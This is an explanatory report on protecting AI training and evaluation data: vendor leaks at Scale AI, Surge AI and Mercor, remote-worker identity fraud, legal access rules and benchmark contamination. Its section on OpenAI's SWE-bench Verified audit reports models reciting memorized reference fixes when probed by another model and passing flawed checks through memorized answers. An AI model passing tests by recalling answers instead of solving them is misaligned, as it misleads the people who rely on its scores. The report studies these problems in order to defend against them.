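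- Breach notice. The vendor must report a leak within a fixed time. If the worker, the platform and the vendor each have 72 hours to tell the next party, the news can take nine days to reach the developer. It is better for every party to report straight to the developer.
- Audit right. The developer may inspect the vendor's systems and records. This is the only one of the six terms that lets it find a problem before the damage occurs, and it is worthless if nobody uses it.
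- Return or destruction. The vendor must hand back or erase the data when the work ends, and confirm that its subcontractors and workers have done so. It can check its own servers, but it mostly has to take a worker's word about a home computer.

Contracts between developers and their vendors are generally secret, so outsiders can't tell which of these terms applied in the cases below.

### Open documents at Scale AI and Surge AI

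In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes the 85 documents the reporters saw, which ran to thousands of pages. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google that covered weaknesses in its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how workers should correct them. Scale had tried to hide the customer's name but left Google's branding in some files. Other documents contained 700 prompts from an xAI project called Xylophone and speech clips that workers had labelled for Meta.

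Strangers could also edit some of the files. Someone who changed a sentence in a rating manual could have altered thousands of workers' judgements, and so the training data, without breaking into anything. Ticong does not report that anyone did this, but a developer that receives ratings from a vendor should still keep its own copy of the manual and compare it with the version workers are using.

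The open files also exposed information about the workers. Spreadsheets listed their private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating", and one file named people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned".

Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it manages. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta didn't respond. Ticong also notes, citing Reuters, that Google and Microsoft were backing away from Scale, while OpenAI had been winding down its work there for months. The leak probably doesn't explain much of this, because Meta had bought a $14.3 billion stake in Scale a few weeks earlier, which gave Meta's competitors a good reason to leave regardless of Scale's security.

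A month later, Business Insider found another open file, from the vendor Surge AI. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet in a Google Drive folder that anybody could read. It listed the websites that workers could and could not use when they wrote prompts and answers for Claude, Anthropic's model. The list allowed more than 120 sites, including Harvard University and the Mayo Clinic, and banned more than 50, including the *New York Times*, Reddit and Stanford University. Surge took the file down after the reporters asked about it. Anthropic said it had not known of the list and that Surge had drawn it up independently.

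If Anthropic's account is right, the company couldn't have classified the spreadsheet or limited who read it, because it didn't know the spreadsheet existed. The contents were still sensitive for Anthropic. Nobody has published the reason for the forbidden list, but copyright is the most likely one, and Reddit was already suing Anthropic over its use of data. A developer can reduce the risk of unknown documents like this one by requiring the vendor to submit everything it gives to workers. The developer then has to spend some time reading the material, and it can't later say it didn't know about it.

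### The Mercor breach

The Mercor intrusion began with LiteLLM and Trivy, two pieces of free software that Mercor didn't write. LiteLLM is a library that connects programs to many AI services, and its makers used Trivy, a security scanner, to check their own code. On 19 March 2026, attackers published a tampered version of Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system ran it. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, give the company's account in *Security Townhall Updates*. They say the attack was so damaging because every step of the build shared one environment, that environment held long-lived publishing passwords, and nobody had fixed which version of Trivy to use. This was a failure of least privilege, because a scanner that should only have read code could take the passwords for releasing it.

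On 24 March the attackers used those passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged version were not affected, according to TechInformed, because it specifies the exact version of each component. Mercor was affected, and its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its workers dated 25 June, says an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. Stolen credentials keep working until someone changes them, even after the malicious packages are removed.

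Accounts of what the intruder took come mostly from interested parties. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor didn't answer specific questions about these claims and that the theft of customer datasets was unconfirmed. The group also posted samples that appeared to include Slack messages. If the samples are genuine, project discussions may have leaked even if no finished dataset did.

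*AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* (teiss) summarises the findings Mercor later published. Mercor said that "only a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraud. The first lawsuit referred to more than 40,000 people. Both statements can be true, because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. Mercor also said the effect on customers' data was limited because many customers run the work on their own platforms.

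Developers reacted differently. Meta paused its work with Mercor by early April and has since ended it after a security review. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Anthropic made no public comment at the time. Public information doesn't show whether Meta lost more than the others or was less tolerant of the risk.

### The workers' claims

Workers quickly sued Mercor over the breach, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports at least seven proposed class actions by 23 April. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. The screenshots also matter to customers because they show the tasks on workers' screens. Some plaintiffs also allege that Mercor trained AI models on interviews without adequate disclosure, and trained customers' models on material that may belong to other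 companies. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law.

SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reports that the legal grounds include negligence and breach of implied contract, meaning a promise that a court infers from the parties' conduct. A flow-down clause would have given these workers little to rely on, because it binds them to the customer's rules without giving them any protection in return. The workers had handed over more intimate data than most of the tasks contained, and they depended on general law to protect it.

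Bloomberg Law reports that one suit also names two of Mercor's suppliers, LiteLLM and Delve AI, and relies partly on an Illinois law about AI analysis of video interviews. That law gives job applicants rights to notice, consent and deletion even if no contract grants them. Arbitration could stop much of this litigation before a court decides who was at fault. ClaimsHero, a law firm looking for clients among the workers, says Mercor's standard agreement sends disputes to a private arbitrator. If judges enforce that term, the workers may have to bring their claims one at a time.

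Mercor offered the people it notified two years of free credit monitoring. Its notification letter came almost three months after the intrusion, although the company had emailed workers about an incident in early April. Matching files to people takes time, as Mercor says, but people whose identity documents are for sale need a warning in the first week, even if the company can't yet say exactly what the thief took.

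### What Meta's contract workers could read

In August 2025, Business Insider reported that four contract workers said they had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses while reviewing conversations with Meta's chatbots. They said some people had also sent selfies or explicit photos. Meta had hired the workers through Outlier and another platform, Alignerr, to review these conversations, and the exposure involved no intruder or open link. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, quotes them as saying that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies.

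Meta replied that it has strict policies on employees' and contractors' access to personal data. "We intentionally limit what personal information they see," a spokesperson said, and the company instructs workers on how to handle any they do see. On projects that train its AI to adapt to each user, Meta lets contractors see certain personal information, in line with its published privacy policy.

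Four people can't establish how often this happened, and their comparison with other customers rests on the projects they worked on. But the reply confirms the main point, that some contract workers see personal information with Meta's permission. Human review is also an older practice. Smith recalls that Apple's contractors regularly heard sensitive recordings of people using Siri in 2019, and that Amazon had thousands of people transcribing clips from Alexa.

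Meta's best defence is that an AI can't learn to use personal details if they are removed from every conversation, but this applies only to details that matter to the answer. A worker judging whether a chatbot remembered a user's allergy needs to see the allergy, but not the user's phone number. Software can replace a name with an invented one and keep the conversation readable, as the NSA sheet suggests, though it will miss some details. If 5% of 100,000 conversations contain a phone number and the software finds 98% of them, workers will still see 100 numbers instead of 5,000, so much less depends on instructions for handling them.

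Only the developer can remove personal information from conversations effectively. The vendor's staff can read a conversation once the vendor receives it, and a worker who deletes a phone number has already seen it.

### Real files from old jobs

In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and the training-data firm Handshake AI were asking contract workers for real work from past and current jobs. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment*, each submission paired a task, such as a manager's instructions, with the work the person produced in response, such as a Word document, spreadsheet, slide deck or code repository. The aim was to compare AI with people on realistic office work and to train it to do more of that work.

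OpenAI evidently saw the danger of workers uploading confidential and personal information, and left them to deal with it. It told them to remove such information before uploading anything and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing". It also accepted invented examples if they realistically reflected how someone would respond at work.

A contract worker who used to set prices for a medical-supply company might upload a spreadsheet she built there. She deletes the names of the company and its customers but keeps the discount formula, because the file is useless as an example without it. A competitor would pay for that formula. A scrubbing tool can recognise a phone number, but it probably can't identify a column of percentages as the result of three years of negotiation. If the tool runs in ChatGPT in the ordinary way, she also has to give OpenAI's service the original file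 to have it cleaned.

Hidden data such as revision history and embedded objects often survives manual cleaning of a document, according to Redactable, which sells redaction software and so benefits from concern about the problem. For example, a chart pasted into a report can contain the entire spreadsheet it was made from.

According to Liberal.gr, Evan Brown, an intellectual-property lawyer, told Wired that an AI company working this way takes a great risk because it has to trust workers to judge what is confidential. The woman in the example is in one respect better placed to judge than a stranger at Handshake or OpenAI, because she knows what the spreadsheet means. But she may have no lawyer and no copy of her old employment contract, and she can't easily ask her former employer without revealing what she is about to do. She presumably also earns nothing for a file she withholds. Above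 all, she has no authority over the file, because she was a user of the data and not its owner, yet OpenAI asks her in its instructions to decide as the owner would.

Cleaning the file wouldn't settle who has rights to it either. In the United States, an employer usually owns the copyright in what its staff write at work, whether or not it contains a secret. A company can also be liable under trade-secret law if it acquires a secret and had reason to know that the person supplying it was breaking a duty to keep it confidential. OpenAI could cite its instructions as evidence that it didn't want secrets, but a former employer would argue that a company asking for actual files from people's jobs should expect to receive some.

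The need for realistic files is the strongest defence of the practice, but it does not justify getting them without the owner's consent. Invented office work tends to be too neat. Real requests are vague and real spreadsheets have errors, so a model trained only on tidy examples may fail in an actual office. The developer could buy files from the companies that own them, or pay experts to rebuild a past task around an imaginary company, errors included, though both would be slower and more expensive. OpenAI would presumably object if a former employee gave a competitor's vendor an OpenAI planning document with the names removed, so it should expect other employers to object too.

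### Can a contract transfer the duty?

A developer might argue that its contract has already moved this duty to the vendor, because the vendor promises to protect the data, must pay if it fails, and controls the computers where the data is stored.

The reply is partly right about liability, the obligation to pay for harm. A vendor can agree to compensate the developer, and the developer can require the vendor to carry insurance to back that promise. But compensation doesn't undo a leak, and the GDPR still lets people claim compensation from the developer for harm it is responsible for, even when a vendor shares the blame. The two companies must then divide the cost between themselves. People outside the contract can also sue whoever they think was careless.

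A contract that shifts only part of the loss also gives the vendor too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a leak would cost the developer $50 million, but the contract caps the vendor's liability at $5 million. A new security measure costs $300,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 4% to 2%. The measure is worth buying because it saves an expected $1 million a year in losses, but the vendor's expected saving is only $100,000, so the vendor won't buy it. A vendor that keeps ten such customers' data in one system might decide differently, because one leak could make it liable up to all ten caps, if it could afford to pay them. A vendor may also fear losing customers more than paying damages, though Scale and Surge presumably had that fear and still left files open to anyone with the link.

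Even when liability shifts to another party, each party can prevent only the harm within its control. LiteLLM's makers could have kept passwords away from the Trivy scanner. Mercor could have pinned the version of LiteLLM it installed, and Scale could have turned off public links before reporters found them. No developer's contract was likely to bind Trivy's makers, since companies usually download free software under a licence that disclaims liability.

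Developers decided which conversations to send, whether to remove names first, whether to ask for files from old jobs, and where the work took place. Mercor's statement about customers' own platforms is the best evidence that the location matters. A developer that keeps tasks and manuals on its own system, and gives workers accounts there, leaves little for an intruder at the vendor to take. Mercor had good reason to reassure its customers and gave no numbers, but the mechanism is simple enough to believe.

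Under this arrangement, the developer has to manage accounts for thousands of people it didn't hire, and each account is another way for an attacker to get in. A weakness in the platform could expose the developer's other data, so the platform needs to be separate from its research network. Smaller developers may not be able to run such a platform and will have to rely on the vendor's systems. They can still search for open documents that mention their projects, as the reporters evidently managed to do, and read the manuals their vendors hand out. They can also exercise their right to audit without waiting for a breach.

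## Remote and dispersed teams

A developer that gives contract workers accounts on its own platform may still not know who is sitting at the keyboard. Access control developed in offices, and it usually assumes five things about the user:

- The employer knows the person.
- The person works on a device that the employer manages.
- The device is in a place that the employer controls.
- One country's law applies to everyone involved.
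- The person stays long enough to learn the rules.

A clerk in a hospital records office meets all five conditions, but a chemist in Nairobi who spends six weeks writing questions on her own laptop for a Californian vendor, without ever having met its staff, meets none of them. Employers have substitutes for each condition, but a determined person can get around all of those substitutes.

### Knowing who the worker is

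Employers that never meet their workers rely on documents to check who they are. On Outlier, Scale AI's platform, people submit a name, address and phone number, confirm the number by text message, and provide identity and tax details. These checks show that the named person exists, but not whether that person does the work.

North Korea has exploited this gap. It sends trained workers to countries such as China and Russia, where they take remote technical jobs under false names and earn money for the state. Fortune cites a United Nations estimate that they have brought in $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018. According to the Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, one network used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October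 2024. A judge sentenced Kejia Wang, who managed the American side, to nine years in prison. One of the overseas workers opened files at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment, and the stolen data included information marked as controlled under US arms-export rules.

Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, received a five-year sentence for selling stolen identities that North Korean workers used at 40 US companies, according to the Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

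AI companies are among the targets of North Korean IT workers who apply for jobs under false identities. In *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, Conant and Tilley (2025) linked about 130 of these identities to more than 6,500 first interviews at about 5,000 companies, and found a marked rise in interviews at AI companies from mid-2023. At most 10% of the candidates reached a second interview. The researchers think the rise mainly follows the growth in AI jobs, though they note that training data would attract a state-backed thief. They work for Okta, which sells identity software, and they withheld part of their method to avoid alerting the people they were tracking, so outsiders can't fully check the numbers.

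Data-labelling platforms face a different problem, since the registered person may be real and willingly let someone else use the account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market in rented and sold accounts, many of them on Outlier. Outlier pays according to local wages, so a worker in Kenya can earn much more through a Canadian or Spanish account and split the money with its owner. One Kenyan told the reporters, who were posing as an account owner, that a Canadian gave him 50%. Workers hide their location with residential proxies, which route their traffic through an ordinary home's internet connection. Platforms can recognise and block the addresses of commercial VPN services, but traffic from a residential proxy looks like any other household's.

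The sellers' claims may be unreliable. One said he prepared ten accounts a day, while another took $100 from the reporters and never delivered. The reporters stopped before uploading an identity document, so they didn't learn whether a false account would pass Outlier's checks. A man who said he managed Kenyan workers complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts, so the checks evidently catch some. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification, but it didn't directly address whether the registered person does the work. According to Business Insider's *AI training is booming*, internal documents show that Scale AI has struggled with fraudulent accounts for years.

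Most people who rent accounts probably just want the wages, and AlgorithmWatch doesn't report any stolen datasets. But the confidentiality agreement binds the account's owner in Spain, and the access log records his name, so investigators would question him after a leak even though he had never seen the file.

Employers who don't know a remote worker personally usually check the worker's identity repeatedly instead. Conant and Tilley recommend asking for official documents at several stages of recruitment and employment, and comparing the person's stated location with their internet address, working hours and bank details. Asking a former employer can also work. In The Markup (2026), a hiring editor describes sending a screenshot of a candidate to a publication that had supposedly employed him, and learning that it had hired somebody else. These checks are good at exposing stolen identities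 but worse at exposing rented ones, because the owner can show his face to the camera whenever the platform asks. Paying the same rate for the same task everywhere would remove much of the reason to rent an account, but it would cost the platforms a lot more.

### Company laptops

The company owns a managed laptop and controls its settings remotely. It can encrypt the disk, block memory sticks, prevent the user from installing software and erase everything if the laptop goes missing. It can also block any computer without its digital certificate from its network.

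The certificate proves which laptop is connecting, but not where it is or who is using it. Matthew Knoot ran a "laptop farm" from his homes in Nashville, according to the Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Companies shipped laptops there for "Andrew M.", an American whose identity had been stolen. Knoot installed remote-desktop programs on them, which let a North Korean in China work as if he were in Nashville. The companies paid more than $250,000 for this work and spent over $500,000 checking and repairing their systems afterwards. Knoot received 18 months in prison. Christina Chapman provided a similar service from her home and charged $176,850, Fortune (2025) reports.

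Blocking every program the company hasn't approved would stop Knoot's method. Wang's group also used KVM switches, which plug into a laptop's keyboard, mouse and screen connections and relay them over the internet. Software controls help much less against these, because the laptop detects what looks like an ordinary keyboard and monitor. Handing over the laptop in person would have made both schemes harder, because someone would have had to show up and impersonate Andrew M.

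Managed laptops are better suited to employees than to short-term contract workers. Giving $1,000 laptops to 5,000 contract workers who stay six weeks would cost $5 million, not counting postage and losses.

### Keeping the data on a server

Remote desktops let a company protect its data when workers use computers it doesn't own. The file and the program that opens it stay on the company's server, which sends the worker a live image of the screen and receives keystrokes and mouse movements in return. Knoot's programs used the same technique to give an outsider access. An administrator can switch off copying, printing and file transfer, so the worker's own computer never holds the dataset. When the job ends, the company closes the account and has no files to retrieve from the worker's computer.

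Companies usually combine this with export blocking, software that inspects uploads, emails and pasted text and stops anything that matches a protected file or exceeds a size limit. It works best against bulk copying. Small or disguised transfers are harder to catch, as Linwei Ding's thefts from Google showed.

None of this stops a worker from photographing the screen with a phone. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that criminals got customer records from Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, this way. According to the complaint, Ashita Mishra, who worked in India for the outsourcing company TaskUs, sold pictures of customers' accounts for $200 each and sometimes took 200 in a day. Coinbase says the breach affected more than 69,000 customers and will cost it up to $400 million. TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely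 without merit" and says it found only two employees who stole customer data.

Fortune (2025) reports that low wages made the outsourced agents susceptible to bribes. If the figures in the complaint are right, though, an agent could earn $40,000 for a day's photographs, which no realistic pay rise could match.

Photographs of a screen are a much greater danger to small datasets than to large ones. A thief who took 200 photographs a day, with one item in each, would need 25 days to copy 5,000 commissioned tasks and two and a half days to copy a 500-question test. The answer to a dangerous virology question might fit in one photograph. Copying a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens at the same rate, with 500 tokens in each photograph, would take 100 million days.

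Per-user watermarks help a company identify who photographed a screen. A visible watermark shows the user's name and the time across the screen. A hidden one changes the document itself. If a manual contains 20 sentences that could each be worded in two ways, the company can produce 2^20, or about a million, different versions and give every worker a unique one. The company can trace a leaked copy to an account, even if somebody retyped it word for word. Paraphrasing removes the mark, and two workers who compare their copies can find the differences. The method works better for manuals than for test questions, because rewording a question can make it easier. If someone leaks a document from a rented account, the watermark identifies the account's owner instead of the person who used it.

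### Rules that depend on where the worker lives

A company with one office mostly has to follow one country's rules on who may see its data, but a company with workers in thirty countries has to know where each of them lives, who employs them and sometimes what citizenship they hold.

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which took effect on 8 April 2025, restricts access by six "countries of concern" to large collections of Americans' personal data. *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a summary by the university CU Anschutz, lists the countries as China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule also applies to "covered persons". According to L&E Global's *USA*, these include people who live in those countries and companies that are based there or at least half owned by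 such companies.

The rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 Americans and human genomic data on more than 100, even if the company has removed the names. A developer can have a covered person label 20,000 American patients' conversations only if it meets federal security requirements, which are meant to keep that person from seeing identifiable records. For genomic data above the threshold, the rule forbids the arrangement outright. Companies have also had due-diligence, audit and reporting duties since October 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb.

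The restriction depends on the person's status as well as where the work happens. CustomsMobile's *Covered data transaction* reproduces an example from the rule's text in which a US institution sends American employees to its own laboratory in a country of concern. This isn't a restricted transaction as long as no covered person accesses the data. The rule can also cover AI outputs. The law firm Paul, Weiss says that giving a covered person AI-generated information based on bulk personal identifiers could in some circumstances count as a prohibited sale of data.

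US export rules cover technical information, such as unpublished methods for producing certain pathogens. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, although permanent US residents are exempt. Most published information falls outside these rules, so they would affect few questions taken from textbooks.

Under the GDPR, personal data can normally leave the European Economic Area only if the European Commission considers the destination's protection adequate or the exporter adds safeguards, such as standard contract terms. Letting a company outside the area read the data by remote desktop also counts as a transfer, even if the file stays in Europe. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could read European users' data remotely and the company hadn't shown that the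 data was equally well protected there. Under guidance from the European regulators, an employee who logs in to their own company's system while abroad isn't making a transfer, but the company still has to keep the data secure.

The three sets of rules can therefore apply differently to the same worker. In the table, each hypothetical worker handles American health records above the threshold, controlled technical data and European users' chats.

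| Worker | US bulk-data rule | US export rules | European transfer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a temporary visa, in the developer's California office | Not a covered person, unless the government designates her | Export to China | Her citizenship makes no difference |
| The same employee after she moves to Shanghai | Covered person | Export to China | Usually no new transfer, but the developer must address local risks |
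| Kenyan freelancer in Nairobi, hired through a US vendor | Not a covered person | Export to Kenya | Transfer that needs safeguards |

A worker in Shanghai who rents a Spanish account would appear in the developer's records as a resident of Spain, and the developer would apply the wrong rules. The bulk-data rule punishes only companies that knew or reasonably should have known, so a deceived developer may have a defence, though a weak one if someone logged in to the account at 3 a.m. Madrid time every day.

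### Workers who stay for weeks

Security training is designed for people who will stay long enough to use it. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes labellers who don't know when their next assignment will come or how long it will last. Ettinger, in *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors*, reports that Scale AI dismissed more than 1,000 contractors by email, and that some said the system disconnected them while they were typing. Cutting people off quickly is good security practice, but it doesn't protect any notes they already have at home, and it gives them little reason to be loyal.

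Some workers have no contract, so a flow-down clause can't bind them to confidentiality. Chinese AI companies, for example, recruit Kenyan students over WhatsApp, without contracts, to label videos for about $5.42 a shift, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*.

A developer can build most of the rules into its tools. The platform can show each worker only the current task, hide phone numbers automatically, require a ten-minute lesson before the first file opens, and end access when the task is finished. These controls work for routine handling but not for decisions that need judgement. A worker who finds a suicide threat in a user's conversation needs to know whom to tell, and one in their first week may guess wrong.

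### What monitoring does to workers

Many employers monitor remote workers with software that takes screenshots. Outlier workers told the Guardian that Hubstaff did this while they visited websites, according to the Greek news site in.gr. Scale AI says the system is for calculating pay, not watching people. Eastern Eye reports that some of these workers had to collect and tag material from strangers' social-media profiles, so the screenshots may well contain other people's personal data.

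The lawsuits over the Mercor breach raise similar complaints about a program called Insightful. Hausfeld, a law firm that represents some of the plaintiffs, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that the program captured screenshots of workers' personal devices. The complaint also alleges that Mercor built profiles from automated scores that workers couldn't meaningfully see, correct or challenge. Bindley (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that Mercor shared monitoring data with its clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs in at least four of the suits are independent contractors, which makes it harder to justify monitoring them as closely as employees on company machines.

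The recordings can easily become more sensitive than the work. If 5,000 people each work 20 hours a week and the software takes a picture every ten minutes, the company collects 600,000 images a week. That is too many for anyone to review, but an intruder can still copy them. They may show a worker's bank balance or private messages, and an image of a Restricted file is itself Restricted. A company that installs this software to prevent leaks therefore creates a second dataset to protect, about workers who had little choice about being recorded.

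Screenshots are also poor at catching the thefts that worry developers most. If a worker opens customer records as part of the job and photographs them with a phone, the screenshots will show only normal work. The ordinary access log would be more likely to reveal something unusual, and it contains far less private information.

The remote desktop's session times can show how long hourly workers worked, which answers the best argument for taking screenshots. A developer could record activity only inside that session and delete the records after 30 days unless someone is investigating an incident. It could also keep them from the managers who set pay and shifts, because employers are tempted to reuse such records. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*, a former moderator says that even small drops in measured productivity could affect bonuses, shifts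 and job security.

### When data should stay in a controlled room

A controlled room has computers with no outside connection, a guard who checks identities, and lockers for phones. The work in Indore took place in a staffed service centre, so an office isn't enough if people can bring phones to their desks.

A developer should require people to work in a secure room when a few photographs of the data could do severe, irreversible harm and the work can't be done on a redacted or partial copy. Answers to dangerous virology questions meet this test. Patient notes often don't, because most tasks can be done on a remote desktop using copies without identifying details. The few people who need the originals can go to the room. Commissioned legal tasks don't meet the test either, since the developer can divide them so that each worker sees only a few. For a training corpus, the room adds little,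 because the danger is bulk copying, which the server already limits.

People who work in the same room get to know one another, which makes it easier for them to collude. The complaint against TaskUs alleges that Mishra and an accomplice recruited colleagues and that even team leaders took part. Remote workers who have never met would find such a scheme much harder to organise. A room for hazardous data should therefore have few users, and its supervisor shouldn't report to the users' manager.

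Requiring in-person access also excludes people. If the only room is in San Francisco, a developer loses specialists who can't get a visa, can't leave their children or patients for a week, or have a disability that makes travel difficult. The questions will then reflect the knowledge of those who can come. At $3,000 each, travel for 60 virologists might cost $180,000, which a large developer can afford. Travel for 5,000 people who rate ordinary conversations would cost $15 million, and redaction would protect their data well enough without it.

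Developers would exclude fewer specialists if they rented secure rooms nearby instead of making them travel. Some universities already run such rooms for health research, and professional exam centres routinely check identities and take phones away. A virologist in Nairobi could then use a room in the city instead of flying to California. Opening the file there would still be an export to Kenya, so the developer would first have to find out whether it needed a licence.

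## Keeping evaluation sets secret

Most test questions, such as geometry problems or bug reports, are harmless to read, so they don't need the controlled rooms that keep dangerous answers away from people who might use them. They mainly need to stay out of training data so that scores remain meaningful. A million people could read a geometry problem without spoiling it as a test, provided that none of them trains models or posts it where a crawler will find it. The developer's own researchers can therefore do the most damage, although they are allowed to read almost everything else.

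### Contamination without a leak

A leak happens when someone sees a test without permission, while contamination happens when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. Either can happen without the other. If someone steals an evaluation set but never trains a model, scores on the test stay sound until the copy spreads. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, could never leak because anyone may download it, but models have trained on its contents.

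The two problems need different controls. Access lists and encryption deal with leaks, and filtering the corpus deals with contamination.

A test can also lose its value without a leak or contamination. Suppose researchers who are allowed to see the test questions notice that many of those their model got wrong concern knot theory, so they order 2,000 new practice tasks about knots. The model's score rises by more than its general ability in mathematics, because the practice was aimed at the test. A need-to-know rule can prevent this by keeping the questions, and the list of failures, away from the people who choose the training data.

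Secrecy also allows more realistic tests. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a run in which models could search the web while working on very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI considers this fair because the problems aren't public and a human mathematician would also look up papers. If the problems were public, a model might find the answers online.

### What a leaked quarter does to a score

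Suppose a model can truly solve 40% of a test's questions, and a quarter of the questions were in its training data, so it always gets those right. If the exposed questions are no easier or harder than the others, its score is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 40% = 55%

In general, a model that truly solves a share *p* of the questions and has seen a share *c* of them scores *p* + *c*(1 − *p*). Weaker models gain more from this exposure. If a quarter of the questions are exposed, a model that solves 10% scores 32.5%, while one that solves 80% scores 85%. Contamination makes models look more alike than they are and can reverse their order. For example, a clean model that solves 50% would rank below a contaminated one that solves 40% but scores 55%.

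The usual way to detect the problem is to keep some questions back and compare. Suppose the test has 250 public questions and 50 held-out ones of the same difficulty. The contaminated model scores 55% on the public questions and 40% on the held-out ones, a gap of 15 points. But both scores are partly luck. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is about 3.1 points for the public questions and 6.9 points for the held-out ones. For the gap between them it is

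√(0.55 × 0.45 / 250 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 50) ≈ 7.6 points

Researchers usually treat a gap as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 14.9 points. The expected gap of 15 points is barely above that threshold, so the measured gap would fall short of it, and the test would miss this contamination, about half the time. To catch it four times out of five, the owner would need about 130 held-out questions.

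Smaller leaks are hard to detect. If only 10% of the questions had leaked, the model would score 46% instead of 40%. With only 250 public questions, chance variation is too large to detect a six-point gap reliably, however many held-out questions are used. Similar scores on both sets are therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen leaked questions.

The comparison also assumes that the owner picked the held-out questions at random. If the owner held back the newest or hardest ones, a gap would appear even for a model that had seen none of the questions.

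Scores on held-out questions also become less reliable when the questions are reused. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 40%, scores each version on the 50 held-out questions and releases the best. If luck affects each version independently, the best of the 20 scores will be around 53% on average, nearly the same false improvement as from the leaked quarter. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. The test's owner can reduce it further by limiting how many times a developer may be scored, or by reporting only one score per release.

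### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The benchmark takes its problems from the public history of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden checks. The original fix, which serves as the reference answer, is on the open web with the rest of the project's history.

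OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated search for contamination. For each problem, GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It had 15 turns to get them to recite details, and could change its approach after each answer. Another model rated how much each answer revealed, and a further check looked for cases in which GPT-5 had revealed the details itself. OpenAI's staff then read the strongest examples.

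All three models could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce parts of both, including the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

The search proves that the models had seen some of the problems. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI gave no estimate of *c*, the share of the 500 problems that each model had seen. A model may also recite a repair when coaxed and still work out the problem independently when tested.

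The better evidence of inflated scores comes from faulty problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in about 82 (59.4%). One check accepts only repairs that use a function name the problem description never mentions. A model working only from the description would have to guess the name, but one that remembers the project's history would know it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one from the Django project, it recalled a detail from Django's release notes.

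If no model could solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains would soon have depended on luck or memorized answers. Test makers could deliberately include a few questions that have no honest solution, since a model that gets them right has probably seen the answer key.

OpenAI competes with the other two developers in selling coding tools, so it had an interest in how people judged the benchmark. But it reported contamination in its own model too, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". As a stopgap, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, another public benchmark, where the same search found rarer and less severe contamination. No model could recite a complete repair from it.

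### Marker strings, passwords and fresh questions

A marker string is a long random sequence of characters that a test's creators put in every file of the test. It is too long to occur by chance, so a developer can search a corpus for it and discard every file that contains it. It also helps detect filtering failures, because a model that can complete the string from its first few characters has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it.

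Filtering by marker string works only if developers cooperate, and after its audit OpenAI advised them to follow such markers strictly. The filter also misses test material that has been separated from the string, as when someone copies a single question into a forum post or translates it. A stronger filter compares the corpus with the test itself and removes passages that share long runs of words with it, but the staff who build that filter need a copy of the test. They could instead use fingerprints of short passages, which reveal less.

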